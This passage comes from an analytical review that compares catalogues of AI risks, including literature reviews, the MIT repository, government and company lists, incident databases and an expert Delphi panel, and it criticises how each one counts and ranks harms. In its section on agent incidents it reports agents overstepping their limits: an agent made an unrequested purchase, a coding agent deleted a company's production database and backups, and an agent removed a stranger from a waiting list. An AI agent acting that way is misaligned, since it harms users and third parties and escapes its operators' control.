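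He then coded the papers paragraph by paragraph, labelling every statement about harms, opportunities, values or what people ought to do. He had no fixed set of labels and created a new one whenever no existing label fit. A paragraph about the Avianca case, for instance, might have received one label for fabricated references and another for the need to check a model's output by hand, since both points appear in his results. In a second pass he rechecked the labels, merged those that meant much the same, and grouped the rest. He ended up with 378 issues in 19 topics.

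The total depends heavily on which issues are merged. Cheating in an online exam and handing in a generated essay, for example, could reasonably count as one issue or two. Hagendorff put the full list online, so readers can at least see which issues he counted separately.

### Attention is not danger

Hagendorff ranked the topics by how often the papers mention them. Fairness came first by a wide margin, followed by safety, harmful content, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and privacy. The remaining topics, in order, were people's interaction with AI, security, education, alignment (making AI systems act on human values), cybercrime, governance, job losses, transparency, auditing, sustainability, art, copyright, writing and research, and a miscellaneous group.

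He calls this a "descending order of importance", which is misleading because he ranked the topics by number of mentions. Authors may write about a topic because it is dangerous, but also because it is easy to study or already fashionable. A hospital deciding what to guard against can't conclude from this ranking that biased answers would harm its patients more than false ones.

The order also depends on the search. Five of the 29 keyword combinations and two of the five requests to Elicit were about safety or alignment. No combination or request named education, copyright or the environment. Safety might have ranked second anyway, but the search was more likely to find papers about it. Hagendorff acknowledges that his choice of terms affected the proportions.

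The ranking also depends on how issues are grouped. He put biased output under fairness, along with the power of large AI companies, unequal access in poorer countries, and the lack of diversity among AI researchers. He treated attacks on AI systems and crimes committed with their help as separate topics, which ranked seventh and tenth. Splitting up fairness and combining those two could produce a different ranking from the same papers.

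Hagendorff argues that the literature is biased towards the negative, and that some risks are prominent because papers keep repeating them. One paper makes a claim, later papers cite it, and others cite those. Readers then see the claim everywhere and assume the evidence is strong. He traced the references behind the claim that language models can help people create pathogens and found only a handful of experiments. In his view, these could not show that the models helped more than a search engine.

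His other examples are less convincing. Many papers warn that language models leak personal information. Hagendorff replies that a real privacy violation requires connecting the information with the right person, which the models are bad at. That is a narrow test, since a leaked phone number can cause its owner trouble even if the model cannot name them. He also objects to the focus on carbon emissions, arguing that AI systems emit less than people doing the same tasks. But this comparison does not show that using a chatbot reduces emissions, because a writer who hands it a task still has a home to heat.

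Some of his judgements are also out of date. In early 2024 he listed cyberattacks among the fears with little evidence behind them, but by late 2026 there was plenty of evidence that attackers use AI. His point about citation still holds, because the number of papers repeating a warning was a poor guide to its truth, even if the warning later proved right.

Like the ETICA project, Hagendorff could find only issues that others had already written about. He criticizes the literature for ignoring the effects of generative AI on animals, which Stahl and Eke had to consider because Brey's checklist included them. He also found little about agents, although they became one of the main uses of the technology within two years.

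### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a catalogue compiled from other catalogues. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) looked for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks, copied out the entries, and sorted them all the same way. The repository covers every kind of AI, though many of its sources deal specifically with language models or generative AI. The first version, from August 2024, contained 777 risks from 43 frameworks. The version that the journal *Patterns* published in March 2026 has 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

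The team's database searches and citation checks produced 17,288 records, too many to read. Two researchers therefore used a program that learned from their decisions and showed them the records most likely to be relevant first. They planned to stop when 50 records in a row were irrelevant and other conditions were met, including finding four papers they already knew were important. The program had ranked one of the four several thousand places down the queue. When the researchers switched to a different model, that paper appeared within the first two records. The check caught this problem, but a search of this kind can easily miss a relevant paper that nobody has thought to test for.

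The team found 21 frameworks through its search, another 13 through citations and nine through expert suggestions. Authors, other experts or the public recommended all 31 frameworks added since then, so more than half of the 74 came from recommendations. This is a practical way to keep a catalogue up to date, but it favours work known to people in contact with the project. The team also excluded documents in languages other than English and those about a single sector or a single kind of risk.

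Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. They picked an existing taxonomy, tried to place the entries in it, changed the categories where entries did not fit, and repeated these steps until the categories were stable. This is faster than building a taxonomy from nothing, but the existing taxonomy influences what the compilers notice. They carried out the whole process twice because some of their sources classified risks by cause and others by effect.

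The causal taxonomy is adapted from Yampolskiy's scheme of cause, intent and timing, and allows "other" under each heading for risks that are mixed or unclear. Using a chatbot to write fake news for political gain, for example, is coded as a risk caused intentionally by a human after release. This combination is the most common, at 18% of entries. Another 14% are risks caused unintentionally by AI after release, such as a chatbot misinforming a user by mistake. Overall, the coders attributed 42% of entries to AI systems and 38% to humans, and placed 62% after release and 13% before it.

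These percentages describe how authors write about risks, because the coders followed each author's wording and did not investigate causes. The coders attributed 71% of the entries on unfair discrimination to AI systems and 13% to humans, yet Slattery and colleagues themselves trace such discrimination to the beliefs of the people who design the systems and choose the data. The wording "the model discriminates" makes the model the subject of the sentence but does not establish what caused the discrimination.

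The team built the domain taxonomy, which sorts risks by their effects, by starting with DeepMind's six areas. It added a seventh domain because many entries about unreliable or uncontrollable systems did not fit. It also made room for attacks on AI systems, races between developers and failures of regulation. The finished taxonomy has 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of entries | Share of documents |
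|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment; toxic content; worse performance for some groups | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Leaked or inferred private information; attacks on AI systems | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared reality | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation | 16% | 73% |
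| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human autonomy | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs; devalued human work; races between developers; failed governance; environmental damage | 19% | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Systems pursuing their own goals; dangerous capabilities; unreliability; opacity; welfare of AI systems; interactions between AI agents | 26% | 78% |

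The share of entries is a weak measure even of attention, because an author who splits a subject into many parts adds more entries. Risks from interactions between AI agents make up 3% of the entries but come from only five documents, one of which covers nothing else. The share of documents is a somewhat better measure, because each framework counts once regardless of length. By that measure, the welfare of AI systems is the most neglected subject, covered in two documents.

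### How the repository grew, and what single frameworks miss

The repository more than doubled in size in 16 months, but its categories hardly changed. The only subdomain added since 2024 covers interactions between AI agents and raised the total from 23 to 24, so most of the new entries describe familiar kinds of risk. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), nine frameworks added in April 2025 brought about 600 new entries, while another nine added that December brought only about 200. The December release, Version 4, has the same 74 frameworks as the *Patterns* article. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the repository, lists no later version in its resource guide.

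When the first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository came out, the fullest framework it drew on, a long study of AI assistants by Gabriel and colleagues, covered 16 of its 23 subdomains of risk. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, announced that even the most thorough framework overlooked about 30% of the risks, but that figure is the share of subdomains missed. The study contained far fewer than 70% of the repository's 777 entries.

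The fullest framework in the 2026 version, by Gipiškis and colleagues, covers 20 of the 24 subdomains. It omits unequal performance across groups, the loss of a shared reality, the devaluation of human work, and the welfare of AI systems. The typical framework still covers only eight subdomains. A company that uses a single published list as its checklist will probably overlook whole categories of risk, which is the best argument for having the repository.

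Low coverage can also result from how a document was coded. According to the repository, Stahl and Eke's study of ChatGPT, one of the 74 documents, covers only two subdomains, environmental damage and the devaluation of human work. But the study scored 93 issues, including safety, privacy and bias. The MIT coders most likely recorded its broad groups of concerns rather than the individual issues.

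Slattery and colleagues acknowledge such weaknesses. One person coded each risk, consulting the others where necessary, and nobody has tested whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way. About one entry in eight was too vague to place in a domain or was not a risk by the team's definition. One rejected entry was "Governance – Regulation", from Hagendorff, whose review did not explain how regulation was a risk. His 378 issues include many recommendations, such as calls for watermarks or binding safety standards, so not all of them are risks.

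The 74 frameworks are not independent of one another either. They include the 2021 and 2022 versions of DeepMind's taxonomy, a 2023 paper by some of the same researchers, and Hagendorff's review, for which he coded 179 papers, including the 2022 taxonomy. A risk that Weidinger and colleagues described in 2021 can therefore appear in four documents without anyone having discovered it again. Counting frameworks does not remove the repetition that Hagendorff found in individual papers.

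Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk in the repository is, or how one risk affects another. Users can therefore look up the risks people have described, but they need other evidence to decide which risks to spend money on reducing first.

### Why the totals differ so much

For a smaller review, *Ethical Issues in Large Language Models*, Laakso, Kemell and Nurminen searched three academic databases in June 2023 and narrowed 1,647 results to 116 papers. Unlike Hagendorff, they accepted only peer-reviewed work. They found 434 issues, sorted them into 39 categories, and grouped those under the seven requirements of the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote before ChatGPT existed.

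They concluded that language models raise new practical problems, but that these fit conceptually within the existing principles of AI ethics. That may be right, but their method made them likely to reach this conclusion even if it was wrong. Their search terms included variants of "fair", "transparency" and "privacy" taken from the same AI ethics guidelines, so the search was less likely to find a paper on an unfamiliar problem that used none of the expected words. They then used the guidelines to organise the results.

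Their review is more useful for showing that a popular concern can have little evidence behind it. Twenty-one of the papers raise the concern that students will cheat or stop learning, but only three of these are empirical. The evidence for data leaks is stronger. Laakso and colleagues cite four studies that demonstrated leaks in existing models, and they report that memorisation seems to increase with a model's capacity. This evidence makes Hagendorff's doubts about the risk look weaker.

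*Ethical Concerns of Generative AI and Mitigation Strategies* (Huang, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic mapping study, which sorts research on a subject to find where it is plentiful and where it is missing. It covers 39 studies, groups their concerns under just five dimensions, including privacy and bias, and pays more attention to the proposed remedies. Of the 39 studies, 26 proposed remedies without any empirical evaluation, so a catalogue that lists a remedy next to each risk may give readers a false sense of security.

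| Review | Material | What the compilers counted | Total | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff | 179 papers | Distinct points about ethics, including recommendations and opportunities | 378 | 19 topics |
| Slattery and colleagues | 74 frameworks | Entries as their authors wrote them, including repeats | 1,725 | 24 subdomains |
| Laakso and colleagues | 116 papers | Each occurrence of an issue in a paper | 434 | 39 categories |
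| Huang and colleagues | 39 studies | Broad dimensions only | None | 5 dimensions |

Student cheating is an example of how the counts differ. It appears in 21 papers, so it accounts for at least 21 of Laakso and colleagues' 434 issues, but only one of their 39 categories. Hagendorff merged passages about it into a few issues under education. The MIT repository can list cheating once for every framework that includes it, and its coders classify it as fraud. Huang and colleagues use five dimensions, which are too broad to show cheating separately.

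The MIT team copied general headings and the specific risks beneath them as separate entries, and did so for every framework, so its total of 1,725 is not evidence that AI has more than four times as many risks as Hagendorff thought. Roughly 75 of the entries concern the leaking or guessing of private information, and a compiler who merged duplicates might reduce these to a handful.

### Lists from companies and governments

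Academic papers mostly list the risks that worry researchers. The lists in laws and company policies have more practical force because they record what a government or company has decided to forbid, test or report.

For *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (2024), Zeng, Klyman and colleagues coded eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from AI companies. The resulting taxonomy, AIR 2024, has 314 categories under four headings: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks. Some categories come from combining two lists. For example, the taxonomy pairs ways of violating privacy with types of data, so disclosing someone's health records and disclosing their financial records are separate categories.

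AIR 2024 is long but covers only 11 of the 24 MIT subdomains, by Slattery and colleagues' coding. It has plenty on hate speech, fraud, weapons and surveillance, but nothing under misinformation in the sense of honest error, so it would give a lawyer little warning of what happened to Schwartz. It also has nothing under the failures and limitations of AI systems, or on environmental damage. The sources probably explain these gaps. Many company policies are rules about what users may do, such as a ban on writing propaganda, and a company cannot sensibly forbid a user to receive a false answer.

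AIR 2024 reflects policies as they stood when it was compiled, and companies and governments have kept revising them. The team also wrote 5,694 prompts to match its categories. Developers can use this test, called AIR-Bench 2024, to check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the narrow categories help with this.

NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, is much shorter. Its 12 risks are:

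- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- threats to data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation
- problems in how people and AI systems work together, such as overreliance
- threats to information integrity, such as disinformation
- threats to information security
- infringement of intellectual property
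- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- weaknesses in components and data from other suppliers

For each risk, NIST suggests actions an organisation can take, more than 200 in all, but it does not rank the risks. It included only risks for which it saw existing evidence, leaving out speculative dangers from more advanced future systems. This makes the list easier to defend, but it also becomes outdated sooner. Slattery and colleagues find that the profile covers ten of their subdomains, but not inequality, concentrated power or systems that pursue their own goals.

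The MIT coders also record nothing in the list on attacks against AI systems, although its information security entry covers both attacks carried out with AI and attacks on AI. They put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain, so the totals can omit half of a two-part entry. Organisations that use the repository to look for gaps in an official list should therefore check the original before concluding that something is missing.

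NIST's generative AI profile is voluntary. NIST wrote it under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST did not withdraw the profile at that point. The profile's entries on bias, information integrity and the environment are close to subjects that the White House later told NIST to remove from its main framework, so they are more likely to be dropped than the entry on weapons.

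The EU's list is shorter still. Under the AI Act, companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks that arise from the models' advanced capabilities and could harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, offers companies a way to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that they must always consider:

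- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The four named risks are a minimum, because companies must also look for other systemic risks that their particular models may pose. A company has to deal with a named risk whether or not its own staff would have thought of it. The first draft, from November 2024, also named large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research, but neither is among the final four. Nobody had shown in the eight months between the first draft and the final list that discrimination had become less likely or less serious, so the final list is not a reliable ranking of dangers.

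Everyday errors such as invented precedents fall outside the chapter's purpose, even when they affect many people, and other parts of EU law cover privacy, discrimination and consumer protection. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it have been binding since August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission powers to enforce them from August 2026. Most leading American developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

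A much larger project examines which risks official documents mention. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), a notice from a research centre at Georgetown University, announced in April that the centre and the MIT team had mapped more than 1,000 documents. The documents come from AGORA, a growing archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar texts from the United States and other countries. The researchers classified each document by the risks, industry and stage of an AI system's life it covers, the people or organisations it concerns, and whether it is in force. The MIT AI Risk Initiative offers the results as online dashboards and advises users to note the date of the data, because the archive keeps changing.

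Readers of such a map need to know each document's legal status. A bill that never passed may mention the same risk as a binding regulation, but only the regulation requires anyone to address it. Even among laws in force, the number that mention a risk is a poor measure of protection, since one strict law may protect people more than 20 that only order a study.

Legislators also decide what to regulate for reasons other than danger, such as a recent scandal, pressure from voters or industry, or the limits of their legal powers. A risk that few laws mention may be minor, neglected, or already covered by older laws that do not refer to AI. For example, the court that punished Mata's lawyers relied on a general rule about honest filings, which would not appear in a search for AI legislation.

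## Lists built from recorded incidents

Incident databases collect events in which, according to a public source, an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Every entry in a catalogue built from such a database is based on at least one reported case, whereas research papers and company policies list what their authors fear or want to forbid. However, the compilers can only count harms that a journalist, a court or a volunteer has already noticed.

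### How three databases collect cases

The best-known collections of recorded incidents are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on policy.

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news article, court filing or other source. Its editors look for an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) ask editors to check whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge whether the system helped cause the event, editors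 consider whether much the same harm would probably have happened without it.

An event counts as a near harm only if luck or outside help prevented the harm. For example, a case qualifies if a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a fraudster who used a cloned voice. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't qualify, because the safeguard worked. Editors also normally leave out false statements that stay in a private draft.

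The AIAAIC team also reviews cases by hand, but it accepts controversies as well as incidents. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), the team defines an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. This definition excludes harms that never become public.

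The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so the monitor includes some events that have not yet caused harm. The OECD does not verify the articles, and it warns that the monitor is likely to count coverage published more than four days after an event as a separate event.

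*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AIAAIC repository held 2,249 records and the AIID 1,505 on 17 June 2026. Each AIID record is an event, with about four reports on average, based on the March 2026 totals in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The OECD gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards its monitor adds each day, around 10 and around 30. Even at the lower rate, the monitor would add about 3,650 entries a year, more than twice the AIID's total.

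The two hand-reviewed databases overlap only partly. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in the AIAAIC repository and 16 in the AIID, but only six in both. The totals also depend on how each database divides events into incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists as unsolved the question of whether a recurring failure should count once or many times. AIID editors may record a disinformation campaign as one incident and add a separate record for a single event within it.

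### Coding 499 incidents

Li and colleagues built a catalogue for generative AI from the AIID and the AIAAIC repository. They kept only the records in which a generative system was at fault, which gave them 499 incidents. They left out the OECD monitor because it collects cases automatically and defines incidents more broadly.

Li and Bickersteth coded the incidents themselves. They practised together on a random tenth, coded the rest independently, and met periodically to settle every disagreement. For each incident they recorded the type of output (such as text or video), up to two affected parties, up to two harms, and every cause that applied. They started from earlier lists, including one by Weidinger and colleagues, and revised the categories as they worked. They identified one harm they had not found in those lists, which they call "overburdening ecosystems". For example, several magazines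 received so many poor machine-written stories that they closed their online submissions.

The final list has 41 harms in 12 categories.

| Category | Times coded | Most frequent harm in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | Impersonation or identity theft (108) |
| Political and economic | 106 | Political manipulation or interference (95) |
| Misinformation | 84 | Spreading misconceptions or false beliefs (68) |
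| Societal and cultural | 80 | Overburdening ecosystems (26) |
| Reputational | 80 | Loss of confidence or trust (58) |
| Representation and toxicity | 71 | Toxic content (48) |
| Psychological | 69 | Sexualisation (46) |
| Financial and business | 62 | Loss of money or earnings (52) |
| Privacy and security | 47 | Cyberattacks; exclusion from decisions about one's data (11 each) |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | Erosion of due process (13) |
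| Physical | 9 | Loss of life (5) |
| Environmental | 2 | Pollution; excessive energy use (1 each) |

The top category, autonomy, is mostly about people losing control of their face, voice or work. Nearly all the harms in it are either impersonation or the loss of copyright and similar rights (69). This differs from medical ethics, where autonomy means a person's right to make their own decisions.

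Li and colleagues call the causes "sociotechnical failure modes". They found 14 and grouped them by the stage at which something went wrong.

| Stage | Total | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198); undisclosed or unwelcome use (80); improper use (23); disputes over whether anyone used AI (7) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56); failure to meet users' expectations in context (36); weakness against manipulative prompts (19); failed safety guardrails (13); lack of common sense (2) |
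| Design | 112 | Problematic collection and use of data (86); poor training data (25); resource demands (3) |
| Release | 9 | Uses the developer did not foresee (6); unclear information about the system's limits (3) |

Malicious use appeared in about 40% of the incidents, and hallucination in 11%. Hallucination was common in systems that produce text, while malicious use was the most common cause of incidents for every other kind of output, largely because of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. Fraudsters used deepfakes to pose as company executives, for example, and others made pornographic deepfakes of people without their knowledge.

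In a preprint from May 2025, Li and colleagues wrote that use-related issues caused most of the incidents. "Caused" is a strong word for a judgement based mostly on news reports. In the published version, they say only that the incidents are "associated with" these issues, and they call the whole analysis "strictly correlative".

### Why one incident can have two causes

In the Avianca case, for example, the output is text. The affected parties are Avianca, an organisation that did not use the chatbot, and society, which in this scheme includes public institutions such as courts. The scheme has room for only two affected parties, so it omits the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. The harms could be erosion of due process and Avianca's financial loss.

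Li and colleagues assign the case two causes, as they do for other court filings with invented citations. The causes are hallucination, because ChatGPT made up the decisions, and improper use, because Schwartz used it for professional work and failed to review the result. They consider both necessary for the harm. The court would not have received false precedents if the model had invented nothing or if the lawyer had looked up the cases, so either the developer or the law firm could have prevented the harm alone.

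Because of the double coding, this case would count toward both the use and development totals, so the figure of 301 does not mean that users rather than the technology were to blame in 60% of incidents. The scheme also has no obvious category for the lawyers' bad faith.

The scheme used to classify incidents can change who is blamed for them. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, classify incidents by whether the system had the traits that workers wanted for the task. They surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers, then used a language model to judge from news reports whether an incident would still have happened if the system had been, for example, practical instead of imaginative. They attribute 83% of workplace incidents to mismatches between the traits workers wanted and those the system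 had, and find that legal incidents tend to involve imaginative AI. They trace 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers' choices.

Under that approach, an invented precedent looks like a design error. But the developers surveyed may not have worked on any of the systems that failed, so their preferences are weak evidence of why those systems were built as they were. And a language model's guess about what would have happened otherwise is no more reliable than a human coder's.

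### Assuming the worst when facts are missing

News reports often omit how an event ended. In such cases, Li and Bickersteth imagined the worst plausible outcome and coded the incident as if that outcome had occurred. In one incident, a chatbot convinced a user to have their dog put down. Nobody could tell from the report whether this was the right decision, so the coders assumed that it was wrong and that the owner suffered significant harm.

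The rule keeps serious cases in the data even when journalists did not follow them up, but it also records some risks as actual harms. A reader who sees 52 cases of financial loss may assume that 52 victims lost money, though the coders may have only inferred the loss in some cases. The paper does not report how many of the 499 incidents they coded this way, so readers cannot subtract them from the totals.

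A related rule probably has more influence on who appears as the victim. If an incident involved more than two harms, the coders kept the two most severe, judging severity partly by how many people were affected. If a faked video of a candidate misled voters, humiliated the candidate and embarrassed the company whose tool produced it, the coders would be most likely to keep the harm to society and least likely to keep the harm to the company.

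The dog does not count as a victim under either rule, because the scheme records only human stakeholders. A compiler who included harm to animals would have coded the same report differently.

### Who gets hurt

Li and colleagues found that most incidents harmed people or groups who had not directly and intentionally interacted with the AI system. They included the subject of a deepfake, a magazine flooded with generated stories, communities such as visual artists, and society as a whole. In all but one case, autonomy harms fell on individuals or organisations other than the user. Only reputational harms tended to fall on the people and companies that used or made the systems.

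Part of this result follows from the definitions. Li and colleagues define malicious use as using AI to facilitate harm to others, so the user could hardly be the main victim in any of the 198 malicious incidents. Counting society, which includes users, as a third party also raises the total. The finding still shows who needs protection in the reported cases. A warning label inside an app, for example, does not protect someone whose face a stranger has put into a pornographic video.

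An earlier study, *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2024), reached the opposite conclusion. De Miguel Velázquez and three colleagues used language models to classify 639 incident reports by what harm occurred, where it originated and who suffered it. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the vast majority of incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the system, and most harms were not malicious. Both studies found that autonomy harms were the most common.

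Li and colleagues think the technology explains the difference. The 2024 study covered all kinds of AI, including systems that classify or predict, while their own study covered only generative AI. It is easier to impersonate someone with a voice generator than with a system that classifies or predicts. They also cite a study of speech generators by Hutiri and colleagues, which found that most harm fell on people other than the user. But that study examined only 35 incidents, and speech generators are unusually well suited to impersonation.

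Evidence from the AI Incident Database (AIID) weakens the explanation that older kinds of AI mainly hurt their direct users. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which also covers AI in general, finds that incidents harmed members of the public in 39% of cases, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%, with some incidents in more than one group. If the explanation were right, the figure for users should be much higher.

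Differing definitions of "user" may account for much of this. *From Incidents to Insights* counts a traveller at border control as a member of the public because she has no alternative. A traveller rejected by a face recognition system there has interacted with it directly but never chose to use it. One study could therefore count her as a direct user and another as a third party, based on the same facts.

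The choice of sample can also reverse a result, even within generative AI. *RealHarm* (2025) examines failures of language model applications from the point of view of the companies that deploy them. It attributes 76% of incidents to flaws in the model and only 15% to intentional abuse. A company's customer service chatbot is more likely to give an embarrassing wrong answer than to produce a deepfake, so a collection of such failures will contain relatively little malicious use.

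In their 2026 study, De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues tested how well a language model could code incidents by asking it whether each of 100 incidents had occurred at work. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two people scored 0.79 with each other. The model scored 0.66 against their agreed answers, and 0.85 after the researchers rewrote its instructions. Both tests used the same 100 incidents, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. Deciding who suffered harm is also harder than deciding whether something happened at work. Li and Bickersteth do not report how often they disagreed before reaching consensus.

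The technology probably makes some difference, but differences in definitions and samples could produce a contrast this large without it. A fair test would have both people and a language model code the same set of generative and non-generative incidents, using the same definition of a user.

### Incidents involving agents

In most of Li and colleagues' incidents, people used a tool to produce text, images or sound. By 2026 the databases also held many cases in which an AI system took actions itself. Wang and colleagues searched the AIID and the AIAAIC repository for failures between people and AI agents, and kept 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They define agents broadly, so in 453 of the incidents a person took part at every step, as in a conversation with a chatbot. In the other 242, the system acted more independently.

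They sorted the failures into 12 types, and an incident could fall under several. The most common was overstepping the user's request, with 261 incidents. In one of these, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The next most common were output whose origin people could not trace (224) and errors that nobody noticed in time (152).

All 12 types occurred at both levels of autonomy, but some occurred mostly at one level. Of 60 incidents in which people could see a failure but had no real chance to stop it, 54 involved the more autonomous systems. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

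Some of these cases harmed third parties without any malicious user. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the member's place. That person had no connection with the agent or its user. In Li and colleagues' data, harm to third parties mostly occurred alongside malicious or undisclosed use, so measures against abusive users would address much of it, though not cases like the gym member's. Wang and colleagues report that people harmed by highly autonomous agents often had no way of interacting with the agents, but they do not count the victims, so the size of this group is unknown.

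Their comparison is also limited because the high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so it partly compares older systems with newer ones. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had set aside, they found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that their search missed about 230 in all. All 23 fit the existing categories.

The databases were not designed for such cases. Wang and colleagues point out that neither records how autonomously a system was running, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result. They also say the records omit who was affected by the outcome, but this criticism seems too harsh because the AIID has a field for harmed parties. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) presents a separate collection that links each relevant case to a known type of agent security failure.

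### Harms that leave no incident

A database of events is poorly suited to harms that build up slowly. Li and colleagues coded only two environmental harms, one job loss, one case of over-reliance and one of addiction. These counts are a poor measure of how serious such problems are, because a data centre's emissions cause harm on no particular date, and a student who gradually stops thinking for herself may never appear in the news. Li and Bickersteth added to this bias towards sudden harms by imagining the worst outcome of single events while deliberately not guessing at cumulative effects.

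Li and colleagues acknowledge that lost critical thinking, psychological addiction and isolation may fall largely on users. If the databases could capture these harms, direct users might make up a much larger share of the victims, which could change the finding about third parties.

Other harms stay out of the databases because someone hides them. Students who cheat with a chatbot have good reason to hide it, and only four of the 499 incidents involve cheating or plagiarism, although researchers often study the subject. Companies have little incentive to publish problems they find during development and testing. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, also finds that developers and users report too few incidents.

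Journalists' choice of stories also biases these lists. A celebrity deepfake makes a better story than a badly cleaned dataset, so celebrity deepfakes are probably over-represented and badly cleaned datasets under-represented. The AI Incident Database (2024) announced that it was working to include more non-English sources because it may be overlooking harms outside the English-speaking world.

General databases can miss most cases of a harm even when courts document it publicly. Li and colleagues coded erosion of due process 13 times, while Charlotin's specialist database has more than 2,300 cases. Timing explains part of the gap, since more than half of Charlotin's cases date from 2026. Charlotin also searches for one kind of harm, whereas the general databases rely on people submitting cases or on news coverage.

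Trends are difficult to interpret for similar reasons. TIME wrote in January 2026 that reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination had fallen in 2025, while reports of harmful interactions between people and chatbots had risen. Misinformation may have declined, or editors may have stopped treating each new fake image as news. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) suggests treating the counts as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, even if a database counts some incidents twice. That is sensible for a total, but the counts do not justify ranking one harm above another, because under-reporting probably differs between them.

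The databases also leave out benefits. If ChatGPT helps a tenant write a successful complaint to a landlord, no editor records it. Li and colleagues argue that the benefits of generative AI go mostly to its users while third parties bear many of the worst harms, which would matter to anyone weighing benefits against harms. Their incidents support only the claim about harms, because they had no data on who benefited or by how much.

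## Ratings by expert panels

Records of past incidents are a poor guide to how likely a harm will be in the next few years, and they leave out disasters that have not happened yet. Compilers can instead ask people who study AI risks for their estimates. Stahl and Eke's ratings came from two people with similar backgrounds. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland collected ratings from 272 experts in a Delphi study, which let the experts learn from one another without meeting.

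### How a Delphi study works

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds, separately and anonymously, and explain their answers. After each round, the organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons behind them, and the experts can then change their answers. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an experiment with the method in 1963. Researchers use it when they have too little data to calculate an answer. Insurers can estimate the likelihood of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

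Anonymity addresses the tendency of junior committee members to go along with senior ones. Repeated rounds help separate real disagreements from misunderstandings, because an expert who misread a definition can notice the mistake from the comments. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, one expert first rated schools and universities as minimally vulnerable to risks from interacting AI agents. After reading others' comments, the expert considered how tutoring bots and grading systems might combine student data, and changed the rating to highly vulnerable. Another expert acknowledged being outside the consensus on false information but kept the same rating.

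A panel that reaches agreement this way can still be wrong. Experts who have read the same papers can persuade one another of the same mistake, and people who find the majority unreasonable may drop out.

### Who the experts were

Saeri and colleagues ran one survey round a month from September to November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team recruited through its own database, nominations from participants, professional networks and a public form open to volunteers. Of the 826 people it invited from the database or after a nomination, 163 completed the survey.

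The panel included staff of the Korean and British AI safety institutes and risk managers from financial companies, according to the MIT team's results page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and only nine at companies that build the most advanced AI. About four in five came from Europe or North America.

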